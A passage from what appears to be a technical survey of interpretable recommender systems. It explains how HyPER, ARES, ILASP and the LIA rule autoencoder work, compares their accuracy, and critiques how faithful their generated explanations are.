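- Ben is similar to Ana, so her rating should be at least as high as his.

Without the last rule, the predictions would be 0.4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. With it, the total penalty is lowest at 0.6 for Ana and 0.8 for Ben. Ana's prediction rises because of Ben's taste for thrillers, and Ben's falls because of Ana's low average.

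This kind of problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Bach and colleagues split it into one small problem for each copy of a rule, solve these separately, and repeatedly average the answers until they agree. On three test problems their method took less than a second, while similar models with true-or-false atoms took about two to four minutes.

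HyPER learns the weights from training data. Roughly, training raises a rule's weight if the model's predictions break the rule more than people's real ratings do, and lowers it if the predictions break it less.

### Other recommenders as rules

The table summarises the rules in HyPER.

| Evidence | What the rules say |
|---|---|
| Similar users | If a similar user rates the item highly, this user will too |
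| Similar items | If this user rates a similar item highly, they will rate this one highly too |
| Descriptions | The same, for items with similar categories or tags |
| Friends | If a friend rates the item highly, this user will too |
| Averages | The rating is close to the user's average, the item's average and the overall average |
| Other recommenders | The rating is close to what another recommender predicts |

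The last row brings in predictions from other methods through two rules, one penalising ratings below the outside prediction and the other penalising ratings above it. PSL treats the prediction as a given value, like Carla's rating, regardless of how it was computed. HyPER uses predictions from matrix factorisation, a Bayesian version of it, and item-based nearest neighbours.

HyPER also uses latent factors less visibly, since two of its four measures of user similarity compare the users' latent vectors. The rule "similar users rate alike" therefore reads the same whether the similarity comes from ratings anyone can look up or from latent vectors, whose numbers have no meaning.

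This design is easy to extend. According to LINQS (2018), the research group behind PSL, a developer with a new data source only has to add a rule and retrain the model.

### Accuracy on Yelp and Last.fm

Kouki and colleagues tested HyPER on two datasets. The Yelp data contain 99,049 ratings of businesses in Scottsdale, Arizona, by 34,454 users. The Last.fm data cover 1,892 users of the music service and 17,632 artists. Last.fm has no star ratings, so Kouki and colleagues estimated them from how often each person had listened to an artist. The table shows the RMSE, where lower is better.

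| Model | Yelp | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Item-based nearest neighbours | 1.216 | 1.408 |
| Matrix factorisation | 1.251 | 1.178 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation | 1.191 | 1.008 |
| Plain average of the three above | 1.179 | 1.067 |
| Bayesian matrix factorisation with friends and descriptions | 1.191 | 1.015 |
| HyPER, averages only | 1.199 | 1.032 |
| HyPER, averages, descriptions and friends | 1.195 | 1.013 |
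| HyPER, outside predictors only | 1.179 | 1.005 |
| HyPER, all rules | 1.173 | 1.001 |

The full version of HyPER had the lowest error on both datasets, and its differences from the competing models were statistically significant but small. Its error was 1.5% below that of Bayesian matrix factorisation on Yelp and 0.7% below on Last.fm. Most of the improvement on Yelp came from combining the three outside predictors. All the other rules together lowered the error by only another 0.006 on Yelp and 0.004 on Last.fm.

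The version with averages, descriptions and friends is more interesting for anyone who wants readable rules. It uses no latent factors, yet its error is within 2% of the full version's on both datasets. This may be due as much to the data as to the rules. Yelp users had rated only about three businesses each, which leaves matrix factorisation little to learn from, and a model that uses only averages already has an error of 1.199. Similar users hardly helped on Yelp, where adding all four kinds of user similarity to user averages reduced the error only from 2.313 to 2.194.

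Bach and colleagues tested readable rules on much denser data, in which each person had rated 100 jokes and the model received half of the ratings. Their rules used averages and the similarity between jokes, with no outside predictor. The best version had a mean squared error about 7% higher than Bayesian matrix factorisation (0.0535 compared with 0.0501, on a normalised scale). The gap in mean absolute error was about 2% and not statistically significant.

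All these tests measure how well a model predicts ratings, so they don't show whether HyPER would put better items at the top of a list.

### Turning rules into sentences

Once HyPER has ranked the items, a program can collect the copies of rules that involve a recommended item and translate them into English. For the band U2, the result might include:

- User Aren, who has similar taste in artists, listens to U2.
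- People who listen to AC/DC, which is in your profile, also listen to U2.
- U2 has similar tags to the Beatles, who are in your profile.
- Your friend Cindy likes U2.

In *User Preferences for Hybrid Explanations* (2017), Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues first tested how to present such explanations. They showed 200 online participants 13 hand-made mock-ups about a restaurant and an imaginary customer. Participants rated how clear, satisfying and convincing each one was. All seven versions in plain English scored better than no explanation, while rules in logical notation scored worse than plain English. Showing the rules' weights in the English text made no significant difference. A Venn diagram scored best among the diagrams and beat five of the English versions.

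The main study, *Generating and Understanding Personalized Explanations in Hybrid Recommender Systems* (Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues, 2019), used real recommendations for 198 people with Last.fm accounts. HyPER picked three artists for each person and produced up to seven styles of explanation.

For the top artist, participants saw one style at a time and rated how persuasive it was. They found explanations based on similar artists the most persuasive, whether the similarity came from listeners or from the artists' tags as a whole. Explanations based on similar users, friends, popularity or a single shared tag scored lower. For the second artist, participants ranked the styles and could leave out any that didn't interest them. 39% ranked none, mostly because of a technical fault. The rest ranked 4.3 on average, and Kouki and colleagues recommend showing three or four. For the third artist,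 participants compared text with three kinds of diagram and found the text most persuasive.

Some of these preferences contradict the earlier study, in which people who read about Mary and the restaurant preferred explanations based on similar users and friends to ones based on similar items, and liked the Venn diagram. Perhaps people choose music differently from restaurants, or judge explanations differently when their own taste is involved. The Last.fm result for friends is weak because most participants had no friends on the site, and only 64 saw an explanation based on friends.

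Persuasiveness may not have meant much in this study either. Participants gave the recommended artists an average of 2.1 out of 7 for novelty, so they already knew most of them. People easily believe an explanation for why they were recommended a band they already like. Neither study tested whether the explanations were true to the model or helped people predict what they would enjoy.

### How much of the score is explained?

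The sentences about U2 come from rules that HyPER uses, which makes them more faithful than rules mined from the output of an opaque recommender. But a rule can apply to an item without affecting its score. Suppose the model predicts 0.6 for Ana and a similar user gave the film 0.5. The copy of the rule that links these two users is satisfied, and because the problem is convex, deleting it would not change the solution. A program that lists every rule involving the film would still include it.

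For the study, Kouki and colleagues included at most three instances of each rule in an explanation. They chose the instances with the highest similarity, which are not necessarily the most influential. The explanations also leave out anything that lowered the score. For example, the music version of HyPER has a rule that a user will probably not listen to a given artist, since people listen to only a small fraction of artists, but no explanation mentions this rule.

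With squared penalties, a predicted rating between 0 and 1 is the weighted average of the values towards which the broken rules pull it. Ana's 0.6 in the example above is halfway between her own average of 0.4 and Ben's 0.8. A service could print this calculation, which resembles the sum of item weights in EASE, as a more exact explanation.

Ben's 0.8 is itself a prediction, and it would have been 1 if Ana's average had not pulled it down. The two predictions depend on each other, whereas each line in the four-line derivation about thrillers was a fact, a rule or a consequence of earlier lines. To explain Ana's score completely, the system would have to include Ben's, and then the ratings linked to Ben's, which in a large dataset could involve thousands of people. To find out what would happen without Ben, it would have to solve the problem again. The Last.fm study avoided part of this difficulty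 because HyPER predicted only one participant's artists at a time, though the predictions for different artists could still affect each other.

Using an outside predictor leaves a more serious gap in the explanation. "Matrix factorisation predicts 0.8, so the rating should be close to 0.8" is readable, but the only basis for the rating is a number that nobody can interpret. In the 2015 experiments, the rules for Bayesian matrix factorisation generally had high weights, so these predictions often mattered. A HyPER model with such rules is not a white-box model, even though a person can read every rule in it.

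The music version left these predictors out, and each of its explanations names a kind of evidence that people can understand. One still relies on Last.fm's proprietary measure of how similar two artists are. The change also means that the accuracy results and the user studies cover different sets of rules. The 2015 tests established the accuracy of the version with outside predictors, while the 2019 study compared the music version only with random recommendations. Participants rated the accuracy of HyPER's choices at 5.6 out of 7 and the random ones at 3.5.

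Atoms in other PSL systems can also hide a lot of computation. In *Inferring User Preferences by Probabilistic Logical Reasoning over Social Networks*, Li, Ritter and Jurafsky (2014) used PSL and a related logic to infer what Twitter users like, partly from what their spouses like. A separate program had first predicted from people's tweets who was married to whom.

### From HyPER to 2026

*HYPERFAIR* (Dickens, Singh and Getoor, 2020) introduces HyperFair, HyPER's most direct successor, which adds rules about fairness. One such rule is that the average predicted rating should be the same for women and men. Developers can also apply these rules to the output of an opaque recommender by feeding its predictions into HyperFair.

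On about 450,000 film ratings from MovieLens, the PSL model without fairness rules, which also included outside predictors, had an RMSE of 0.931, compared with 0.945 for matrix factorisation. Adding the rule about averages narrowed the gap between women and men from 0.027 to 0.022, but raised the error to 0.945. The rule was easy to read and add, but matrix factorisation with a similar requirement in its training objective had the same error and a gap of only 0.011.

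PSL is also used outside recommendation. *Meta-Path-based Probabilistic Soft Logic for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2023) uses it to predict which drugs act on which targets in the body. *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026), on incomplete arguments, and *CLARK* (2026), on networks of facts, still cite the paper by Bach and colleagues. Some newer recommenders, such as the one in *Modeling Endogenous Logic* (2026), instead combine logic with neural networks. Other researchers train fuzzy rules, whose atoms also have degrees of truth, as a network.

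People write HyPER's rules, and training determines only their weights. Researchers have developed methods that learn PSL rules from data, but Kouki and colleagues did not use them. They left open how to generate suitable explanations from learned rules.

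## ARES: rules with exceptions learned for one user

ARES learns a separate set of rules for each user, whereas HyPER applies the same hand-written rules to everyone. *Argumentation-based Explainable Recommender System with ARES* (Felici, De Angelis and colleagues, 2025) uses it to recommend perfumes. The system is mainly content-based and works from the perfumes' ingredients. Its rules can have exceptions, as in "Ana likes floral ingredients, except jasmine".

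### Assumptions, contraries and attacks

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) is a formal way of reasoning with rules that hold unless there is a reason against them. An ABA framework contains ordinary facts and rules, plus assumptions, which are atoms that hold by default. Each assumption has a contrary, an atom that defeats it. Felici and colleagues give an example that amounts to this:

- Dream Fragrance contains rose, and Printemps contains jasmine.
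- Rose and jasmine are floral.
- If a perfume contains a floral ingredient and that ingredient is acceptable, then the user likes the perfume.
- Jasmine is an exception.

"The ingredient is acceptable" is the assumption, and "the ingredient is an exception" is its contrary. (ARES gives its assumptions labels such as alpha_1 instead of words.)

An argument is a chain of rules that leads from facts and assumptions to a claim. It attacks another argument if its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other relies on.

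| Argument | Assumption it relies on | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rose is acceptable | The user likes Dream Fragrance |
| 2 | Jasmine is acceptable | The user likes Printemps |
| 3 | None | Jasmine is an exception |

Argument 3 attacks argument 2, and this is the only attack among the three. To decide which claims to accept, the system looks for a stable extension, which is a set of arguments that do not attack each other and that together attack every argument outside the set. Here that set contains arguments 1 and 3, so the system accepts that the user likes Dream Fragrance and does not accept that the user likes Printemps.

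An exception blocks only the argument it applies to, so the system can still accept a perfume because of another argument. If a third perfume contained both rose and jasmine, the argument from jasmine would fail, but the system would accept the perfume because of the argument from rose.

Some frameworks have several stable extensions, and the learning program in ARES needs only one that fits its examples. *X-ABALearn* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2026) discusses two people who are both Quakers and Republicans, one a pacifist and the other not. The program can learn general rules that fit both people, but these rules allow either answer for either person. The same could happen if Ana liked one perfume and disliked another with the same listed ingredients. She could then get a valid derivation for a recommendation from rules that also allow the opposite conclusion.

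### Learning from a liked and a disliked perfume

The learning program is called ABALearn, and *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (2024) describes the method behind it. Suppose Ana likes Dream Fragrance and dislikes Printemps. ABALearn knows what the two perfumes contain and proceeds as follows:

1. It memorises the liked perfume: "Ana likes a perfume if it is Dream Fragrance."
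2. It replaces the name with something more general. Dream Fragrance contains rose and rose is floral, so the rule becomes "Ana likes a perfume if it contains a floral ingredient."
3. This rule also covers Printemps, so ABALearn adds an assumption: "Ana likes a perfume if it contains a floral ingredient and that ingredient is acceptable."
4. It records the exception that keeps Printemps out: "Jasmine is an exception."

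If there are more liked perfumes, ABALearn repeats steps 2 to 4 and deletes any memorised perfume that the general rules already cover. The finished framework has to accept every perfume Ana likes and none that she dislikes. ABALearn therefore treats all her answers as correct, so jasmine becomes an exception even if she disliked Printemps only because she had a cold that day.

The example is easy because each perfume has a single listed ingredient. If Printemps contained jasmine, lily and violet, each would support its own argument, and ABALearn would have to block all three to reject the perfume. A liked perfume that contains rose, cedar and vanilla could lead to a rule about floral, woody or oriental ingredients, and Ana's answer would fit all three equally well. The derivation shows which rule ABALearn chose but not that it could have chosen another.

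ARES reduces this guesswork by asking for broader preferences at the start. Users pick images that suggest a type of scent, and if someone picks a woody scene, ARES creates the rule "this user likes perfumes with woody ingredients". It also includes a dummy perfume that fits the rule among the user's liked perfumes, so that later learning doesn't remove the rule for lack of real examples.

In another example from Felici and colleagues, a user has a general preference for sweet ingredients, likes Meltine, which contains vanilla, and dislikes Velvette, which contains sugar. Vanilla counts as oriental in their data. The learned profile is:

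- The user likes perfumes with a sweet ingredient, unless that ingredient is sugar.
- The user likes perfumes with an oriental ingredient.

### The argument tree and its wording

To judge a new perfume, ARES adds its ingredients to the profile as facts. Clingo, a solver for logic programs, then works out whether "the user likes this perfume" follows. For a perfume called Amberlush, two paths lead to this claim. As a tree, they look roughly like this:

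- The user likes Amberlush.
  - The sweet rule applies.
    - Amberlush contains a sweet ingredient (fact).
    - That ingredient is acceptable (assumption, with no exception on record).
  - The oriental rule applies.
    - Amberlush contains amber (fact).
    - Amber is oriental (fact).

ARES sends these paths and the perfume's details to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with instructions to stay faithful to them. The result might read, "We suggest Amberlush because you enjoy sweet and oriental scents."

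Felici and colleagues write that linking the text to the derivation prevents hallucinations, meaning statements the language model makes up. Giving the model the real reason helps, as it did in the film experiment by Wardatzky and colleagues. But the ARES paper reports no check of the generated texts, and a prompt can't guarantee what a language model writes.

*Rule2Text* (2025) tested how well language models put logical rules into words and got the most accurate explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model that ARES uses. An earlier *Rule2Text* paper (2025) found a negligible number of invented or missing names and relations. The explanations were least clear for rules that connect two things through an intermediate node. These results are encouraging, but the rules came from AMIE, a program that finds rules without exceptions. ARES adds exceptions, which are easy to drop in a short text.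 For example, "You enjoy sweet scents" fairly summarizes the first rule in the profile above but omits the part about sugar, so a user who reads it can't notice that ARES wrongly attributed Velvette's failure to sugar.

*Evolving Explanations* (2026) suggests a way to detect such losses. For models that consist of a readable formula, one language model describes the formula in words, a second tries to reconstruct it from the description alone, and a program compares the two formulas numerically. The procedure starts with the simplest description and adds detail as needed. A similar check for ARES could reconstruct a rule from the text and apply it to the catalogue. The rule "likes any sweet ingredient" would accept Velvette, which the real profile rejects, so the check would find the missing exception.

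A language model also interprets the feedback users give in a chat. It identifies which perfume or ingredient they mean and whether the comment is positive. If Ana writes that the amber in one perfume is a bit strong, the model might record that she dislikes amber. Later derivations would then be logically correct but based on a preference she doesn't have.

### Rejecting amber

Contestation means challenging a system's output so that the system has to change. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, argue that a contestable system must be able to explain its reasoning in a dialogue and revise how it makes decisions when an objection succeeds. If a recommender only prints reasons, users can't question those reasons or get the system to change its decisions.

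Suppose the user gets the recommendation for Amberlush and answers that they dislike amber. ABALearn learns from perfumes, not from ingredients, so ARES invents another dummy perfume whose only ingredient is amber and adds it to the disliked ones. The oriental rule would accept this dummy, so ABALearn gives the rule an assumption and records an exception:

| | Rule about oriental ingredients |
|---|---|
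| Before | The user likes perfumes with an oriental ingredient |
| After | The user likes perfumes with an oriental ingredient, unless that ingredient is amber |

The user can read this change and check that it matches the complaint, but it may not have the effect they want. Amber no longer counts in favour of a perfume, but it doesn't count against one either. A perfume with amber and vanilla still passes because vanilla is oriental. Amberlush itself also passes, because the complaint did not affect the sweet rule that supports it.

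If the user also marked Amberlush as disliked, ABALearn would have to block the sweet path too, probably by adding an exception for a sweet ingredient the user never complained about. A user who can't stand amber needs a stronger rule that excludes every perfume containing it. ABA can express such a rule, but the published procedure does not learn it from this complaint.

*Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) develops the theory using the example of a bank that refuses loans to applicants who have had a career break. Jo, who was refused because of maternity leave, objects. The system keeps its rules but adds an exception, so that leave counts as a career break unless it was maternity leave. It then accepts Jo's application and any similar one.

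Adding exceptions is much faster than learning all the rules again. De Angelis and colleagues tested this on six standard datasets, adding ten new examples to each, one by one. On the largest, which describes mushrooms, learning from scratch took 470 to 580 seconds per new example, while adjusting the existing rules took 0.3 to 12 seconds. Both methods produced almost the same number of rules, though the rules themselves may differ.

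De Angelis and colleagues cover only objections to an output. They leave objections to how the system used a rule in a particular case, and objections to a rule in general, to future work. ARES gets around this limit with its dummy perfumes, which turn an objection to an ingredient into an objection to an output. The theory also requires new examples to be consistent with earlier ones, so its guarantees do not cover people who change their minds, although ARES does let users move a perfume from liked to disliked.

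### The part of the ranking that the tree does not cover

The argument tree shows why the profile accepts a perfume, but the profile may accept many perfumes, and ARES still has to choose among them. Before ARES uses the profile, the user states what they want at the moment, such as a summer scent or a certain intensity, and ARES filters and ranks the catalogue by how well each perfume fits that request. This step can remove a perfume that suits the profile perfectly, and ARES doesn't explain the removal to the user.

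ARES ranks the remaining perfumes by

Ranking(A) = 0.5 · C(A) + 0.5 · R(A).

C(A) depends on how many rules in the profile support perfume A. R(A) is a heuristic mix that includes ratings, matching features and differences in intensity. Suppose both parts run from 0 to 1 and two perfumes score as follows:

| Perfume | Supporting rules | C | R | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amberlush | Sweet and oriental | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.700 |
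| A rival | Oriental | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 |

The rival ranks first although it has fewer supporting rules than Amberlush. Its argument tree contains only the oriental rule, which also supports Amberlush, so the tree cannot explain the ranking. The rival ranks first because its R is higher, perhaps as a result of good ratings.

ARES could easily close this gap by printing the values that make up R, which would give the user the other half of the score. These numbers would be less satisfying than the tree, because the equal weights are a design choice that Felici and colleagues calibrated for perfumes and are not derived from the user's preferences.

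### Testing ARES against collaborative filtering

Felici and colleagues hid one perfume from each user's profile, trained ARES on the rest and tested how well it predicted the hidden one. They compared it with four collaborative methods. KNN uses the users most similar to the one receiving recommendations, SVD and NMF are forms of matrix factorisation, and CoClustering sorts users and items into groups. Precision@5 is the share of the five recommended perfumes that the user wanted.

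| Method | RMSE | MAE | Recall@5 | Precision@5 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 1.2351 | 0.9649 | 0.4216 | 0.0952 | 9.16 seconds per user |
| SVD | 1.2495 | 1.0740 | 0.8017 | 0.1629 | 0.53 seconds |
| KNN | 1.3574 | 0.9225 | 0.7982 | 0.1623 | 80.37 seconds |
| NMF | 1.4504 | 1.0001 | 0.7974 | 0.1621 | 1.44 seconds |
| CoClustering | 1.4970 | 1.0360 | 0.8077 | 0.1644 | 1.63 seconds |

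ARES has the lowest RMSE of the five methods and the second-lowest MAE. Felici and colleagues conclude that it "does not sacrifice too much performance" in return for transparency. That is a fair description of the rating errors but not of the recall, which is 47–48% below that of the collaborative methods. Out of ten hidden perfumes, the collaborative methods found about eight and ARES found about four. Recall is the more important result because people see a list of recommendations, not predicted ratings.

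ARES's lead in RMSE is also small, at 1.2% over SVD, and Felici and colleagues report neither a significance test nor the number of users and perfumes. They include no simple baseline, such as predicting each user's average rating, although averages alone came close to the best model on the Yelp data used to test HyPER. They also did not test the two halves of the ranking formula separately, so it is unclear how much the rules contributed to any of these results.

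The recall figures look odd because each method has exactly the same recall for lists of 5, 10 and 15 perfumes. The collaborative methods would have to place every hidden perfume they found among the first five and none in the next ten. Finding 80% of the hidden perfumes this way in a full catalogue would be extraordinary, so each method may have had only a few perfumes to rank.

For ARES, the figures also contradict each other. Multiplying precision by the length of the list gives the average number of wanted perfumes on it:

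| Length of list | Precision | Wanted perfumes per list | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0952 | 0.48 | 0.4216 |
| 10 | 0.0558 | 0.56 | 0.4216 |
| 15 | 0.0381 | 0.57 | 0.4216 |

Recall should rise if longer lists contain more wanted perfumes, so at least one row of the published results must be wrong or use a different definition. With lists of five perfumes, the gap between ARES and the other methods is large in both precision and recall, so it is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful.

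Felici and colleagues suggest that ARES finds fewer perfumes because taste in scent is very subjective, so other people's preferences add information that ingredients don't provide. Argumentation itself may not be the problem. In the earlier *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, Rago, Cocarascu and Toni (2018) report that their hybrid method clearly outperformed SVD, NMF, co-clustering and KNN, though it used a different form of argumentation, in which arguments have numerical strengths. Felici and colleagues plan a hybrid version of ARES that would compare users by the rules it has learned about them.

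They also ran five simulations of repeated feedback from a single user, each with 20 rounds. ARES's error settled at a low level, while KNN's kept fluctuating. They take this as evidence that ARES suits people whose tastes change. One user is very little evidence, and KNN is a weak baseline here because it has no information about ingredients and couldn't use a complaint about amber. A content-based recommender that retrains after every round would be a better comparison. They did not ask any users whether they understood the explanations or found them helpful.

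### ILASP: learning an order of preference

ARES needs its heuristic score because its rules only separate liked perfumes from the rest. ILASP, by contrast, learns rules that put items in order. Researchers have used it to imitate neural networks, as in the recipe study covered earlier and in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), but it can also learn directly from people.

*Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) introduced the method. It learns from pairs of options in which a person prefers one to the other. The learned rules are weak constraints, the same kind of prioritised penalties and bonuses as in the recipe study.

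Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate this with a traveller's choices between journeys. ILASP learns that the traveller wants, in this order,

1. as few walks as possible through areas with a crime rating above 3,
2. as few buses as possible,
3. as little walking as possible.

Applied to the four journeys in their example, these preferences give the following ranking:

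| Journey | Walks through high-crime areas | Buses | Walking distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 500 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 (tied) |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 (tied) |

Journey A ranks above C at the second line because it involves one bus and C involves two. The rules therefore explain both which journeys are acceptable and how they are ranked, with no separate score to explain.

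Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, tested ILASP on real preferences. In the car data, 60 people each compared all 45 pairs of ten cars. The sushi data contain people's rankings of ten types of sushi, and the test used the first 60 people. ILASP learned separate rules for each person from 90% of the pairs and predicted the rest. The table shows the share of correct predictions. The results for the other methods come from an earlier study by Qomariyah and Kazakov.

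| Method | Cars | Sushi |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.76 |
| Decision tree | 0.747 | 0.81 |
| Aleph (another rule learner) | 0.729 | 0.78 |
| ILASP | 0.880 | 0.84 |

For one person, ILASP learned a preference for hybrid cars, then for automatic sedans, then for small engines, and finally for sedans over SUVs. These rules are short enough to read quickly. ILASP was also more accurate than the statistical methods on both datasets.

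Law and colleagues point out a flaw in this test. If somebody prefers car 1 to car 2 and car 2 to car 3, their preference between cars 1 and 3 follows from those two answers, yet that pair may be among the hidden ones. They therefore ran a harder test on the car data, hiding every pair that involved one particular car. ILASP still got 86.3% right, better than the other methods did on the easier test. Law and colleagues did not repeat the harder test for sushi. The comparison also includes no collaborative method, and choosing between two cars is much easier than finding a few good items in a large catalogue.

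Unlike ABALearn, ILASP can ignore examples. It looks for the rules that minimize total length plus penalties for the examples they get wrong. If each wrong pair adds a penalty of 1, a preference with three atoms is worth adding only if it corrects more than three pairs. This keeps the rules short and allows for careless answers, and some people in the car survey did contradict themselves. However, the rules will also be wrong about some choices that the person really meant.

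ILASP's main limitation is the number of rules it can consider. The versions that Law and colleagues describe begin by listing every rule they are allowed to learn. *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial* (D'Asaro, 2026) shows that one possible conclusion, two possible conditions and one variable produce ten candidate rules. A perfume catalogue with hundreds of ingredients would produce far more. FastLAS, a related system, builds candidates from the examples instead of listing them all. It can handle tens of thousands of examples, but it cannot learn preferences.

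## Rules learned by gradient descent: the LIA autoencoder and a fuzzy rule network

ILASP starts by listing every rule it may learn, which is impractical for a catalogue with thousands of films. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, needs no such list. It gives every possible atom in a rule a weight and adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the prediction error. But an atom is either in a rule or not, and gradient descent needs numbers that can change gradually. A recommender called LIA solves this by rounding the weights whenever it makes a prediction, so its rules are ordinary true-or-false statements. A fuzzy rule network keeps the fractional weights, which makes training simpler but the rules harder to read.

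### How LIA builds a rule

*A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (Pan, Wei and Zhu, 2026) presents LIA as collaborative filtering that is readable by design. Like EASE, it learns to reproduce each user's row in a table of ones and zeros. Its only atoms are "the user has watched this film" and "the user has not watched this film", so it needs no descriptions. *Neuro-Symbolic Interpretable Collaborative Filtering for Attribute-based Recommendation* (2022) introduced an earlier system that also learned rules with a neural network, but its rules were about attributes of users and items.

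Each rule in LIA has a weight between −1 and 1 for every film:

- Above 0.5, the rule contains "the user has watched the film".
- Below −0.5, it contains "the user has not watched the film".
- Anywhere in between, the film plays no part in the rule.

A rule joins its atoms with AND if a further number, the gate, is positive, and with OR otherwise. Suppose a rule has the weights 0.8 for film A, −0.7 for film B and 0.3 for film C. With a positive gate it reads "the user has watched A and has not watched B", and with a negative gate "the user has watched A or has not watched B". A rule fires for a user when it is true for them. Ana has watched both films, so only the OR version fires for her.

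A linear layer then turns the rules into scores. Every rule has a separate output weight for every film, and

score of film j = bias of film j + the sum of the output weights from all firing rules to film j.

The bias is a learned starting value that is the same for all users.

### Training with two versions of the same rule

Rounding causes a problem in training. If a weight rises from 0.30 to 0.31, the film stays out of the rule and the error stays the same, so the error can't be used to determine whether the weight moved in the right direction.

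LIA gets around this with gradient grafting, a method from *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (2021), which compares it to joining the stem of one plant to the roots of another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe it in more detail for their classifier, RRL, in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023). The model has two versions that share the same weights. The binary version rounds the weights, so a rule outputs 0 or 1, while the continuous version uses them unrounded, so a rule can output any value between 0 and 1.

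In the forward pass, the binary version computes the scores and the error. In the backward pass, which determines how to change the weights, the program multiplies two rates:

1. how fast the error changes with the rule's output, taken from the binary version
2. how fast the rule's output changes with the weight, taken from the continuous version.

Suppose Ana has watched film D, and an OR rule gives D a weight of 0.495. The film is just outside the rule, and the rule does not fire for her. If the first rate is −0.6 and the second is 0.2, their product is −0.12, so raising the weight should reduce the error. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.012 to 0.507. This puts film D in the rule, which now fires for Ana.

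A simpler method, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding during the backward pass. Wang and colleagues reject it for RRL because gradients at the rounded values mostly contain no useful information. Wei and Zhu (2024), in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, used it successfully in a forerunner of LIA that also learned whether to use AND or OR. They represented true and false as +1 and −1, and computed AND as the minimum and OR as the maximum. They also criticised RRL's training as inefficient because it requires repeated passes, but LIA still uses gradient grafting.

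The continuous version needs its own definition of AND. Multiplying one factor per film, with factors below 1 for films that count against the rule, makes training difficult when there are many films. For example, 1,000 factors of 0.99 multiply to 0.00004, and changing any one weight then has almost no effect on the result. Wang and colleagues first replaced the product v with 1/(1 − log v), which gives 0.09 in this example and lets weight changes affect the result enough for training to use. LIA uses a later variant computed as a matrix multiplication, which is much faster on graphics processors.

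All of this affects only the training. LIA uses the binary version to make recommendations, so a developer reads the same rules that LIA applies, and a film with a weight of 0.49 has no effect.

### Reading a LIA score

Pan and colleagues illustrate LIA with a recommendation of item 1042 to user 42. Two rules fire:

| Rule | Contribution |
|---|---|
| The user has item 5, 23 or 47, or does not have item 12 | +0.82 |
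| The user has item 78, or does not have item 56 | −0.55 |
| Score | +0.27 |

They present the positive total as the reason for the recommendation, but zero is not a meaningful threshold in LIA. Its training objective compares all items' scores with each other, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Whether user 42 gets item 1042 depends on how many other items score above 0.27.

The final sum is a weighted vote, although Pan and colleagues also describe it as a soft version of OR, in which an item is recommended if any active rule supports it. In a logical OR, adding a true statement can never make a true result false. In the example, item 1042 scores 0.82 when only the first rule fires and 0.27 when both do, so the second rule can drop it below another item that scores 0.50. An accurate explanation therefore has to include the active rules that lowered an item's score.

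The two rules also give very little information about user 42. The first fires for everyone except people who have item 12 and none of items 5, 23 and 47. In MovieLens 1M, one of the datasets Pan and colleagues used, an average of 4.47% of users have rated each film. An OR rule that includes "has not watched" for a film of average popularity therefore fires for at least 95.5% of users. LIA removes rules that fire for everyone or for no one, but it keeps a rule that fires for 95% of people. Such a rule works much like the bias, since it gives nearly everyone the same bonus.

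"You have not watched this film" is also a weak reason in itself, because blanks in the table are ambiguous. In the experiments, the blanks include the 30% of interactions held out for validation and testing, so some of the "not watched" atoms are false.

The second example is more convincing. User 42 has watched *The Shawshank Redemption*, *Schindler's List* and *Forrest Gump*, and LIA recommends *The Green Mile* because of two rules:

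- *Shawshank* AND *Schindler's List* AND *Forrest Gump*: +0.87
- *Shawshank* OR *The Godfather* OR *Schindler's List* OR *Goodfellas*: +0.72

The OR rule fires whenever the AND rule does, because they share two films. The table shows what these two rules would add for different viewing histories.

| Films watched | AND rule | OR rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest Gump* only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
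| *Shawshank* only | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| *Shawshank* and *Schindler's List* | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| All three | 0.87 | 0.72 | 1.59 |

*Forrest Gump* adds nothing by itself but adds 0.87 for somebody who has also watched the other two films. EASE can't represent this because it gives each film a fixed weight, and LIME-RS would misreport it for the same reason. LIA uses the combination and shows it in a form most people can follow.

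The explanation is complete only if no other rules fired, and a typical LIA model has many more than two rules. Pan and colleagues don't report how many rules fire for a user or how long the rules are. The average MovieLens 1M user has about 116 films in the training data, so an EASE score for this user is a sum of about 116 terms. LIA's best model on the same data has 2,000 rules, and its sum is shorter only if fewer than 116 of them fire. If many are OR rules with a "has not watched" atom, the sum could easily have several hundred terms.

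### Is LIA more accurate?

Pan and colleagues compared LIA with matrix factorisation, a plain autoencoder and MultVAE, an autoencoder that describes each user by a probability distribution over latent factors. The table shows NDCG@20 on two sets of film ratings and one set of Yelp reviews. The last column gives results for a version of LIA without the gate, in which half the rules always use AND and the other half always use OR.

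| Dataset | Matrix factorisation | Autoencoder | MultVAE | LIA | LIA without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | .3484 | .3394 | .3532 | .3578 | .3129 |
| MovieLens 1M | .3058 | .3102 | .3227 | .3263 | .2718 |
| Yelp | .0747 | .0951 | .0953 | .0982 | .0580 |

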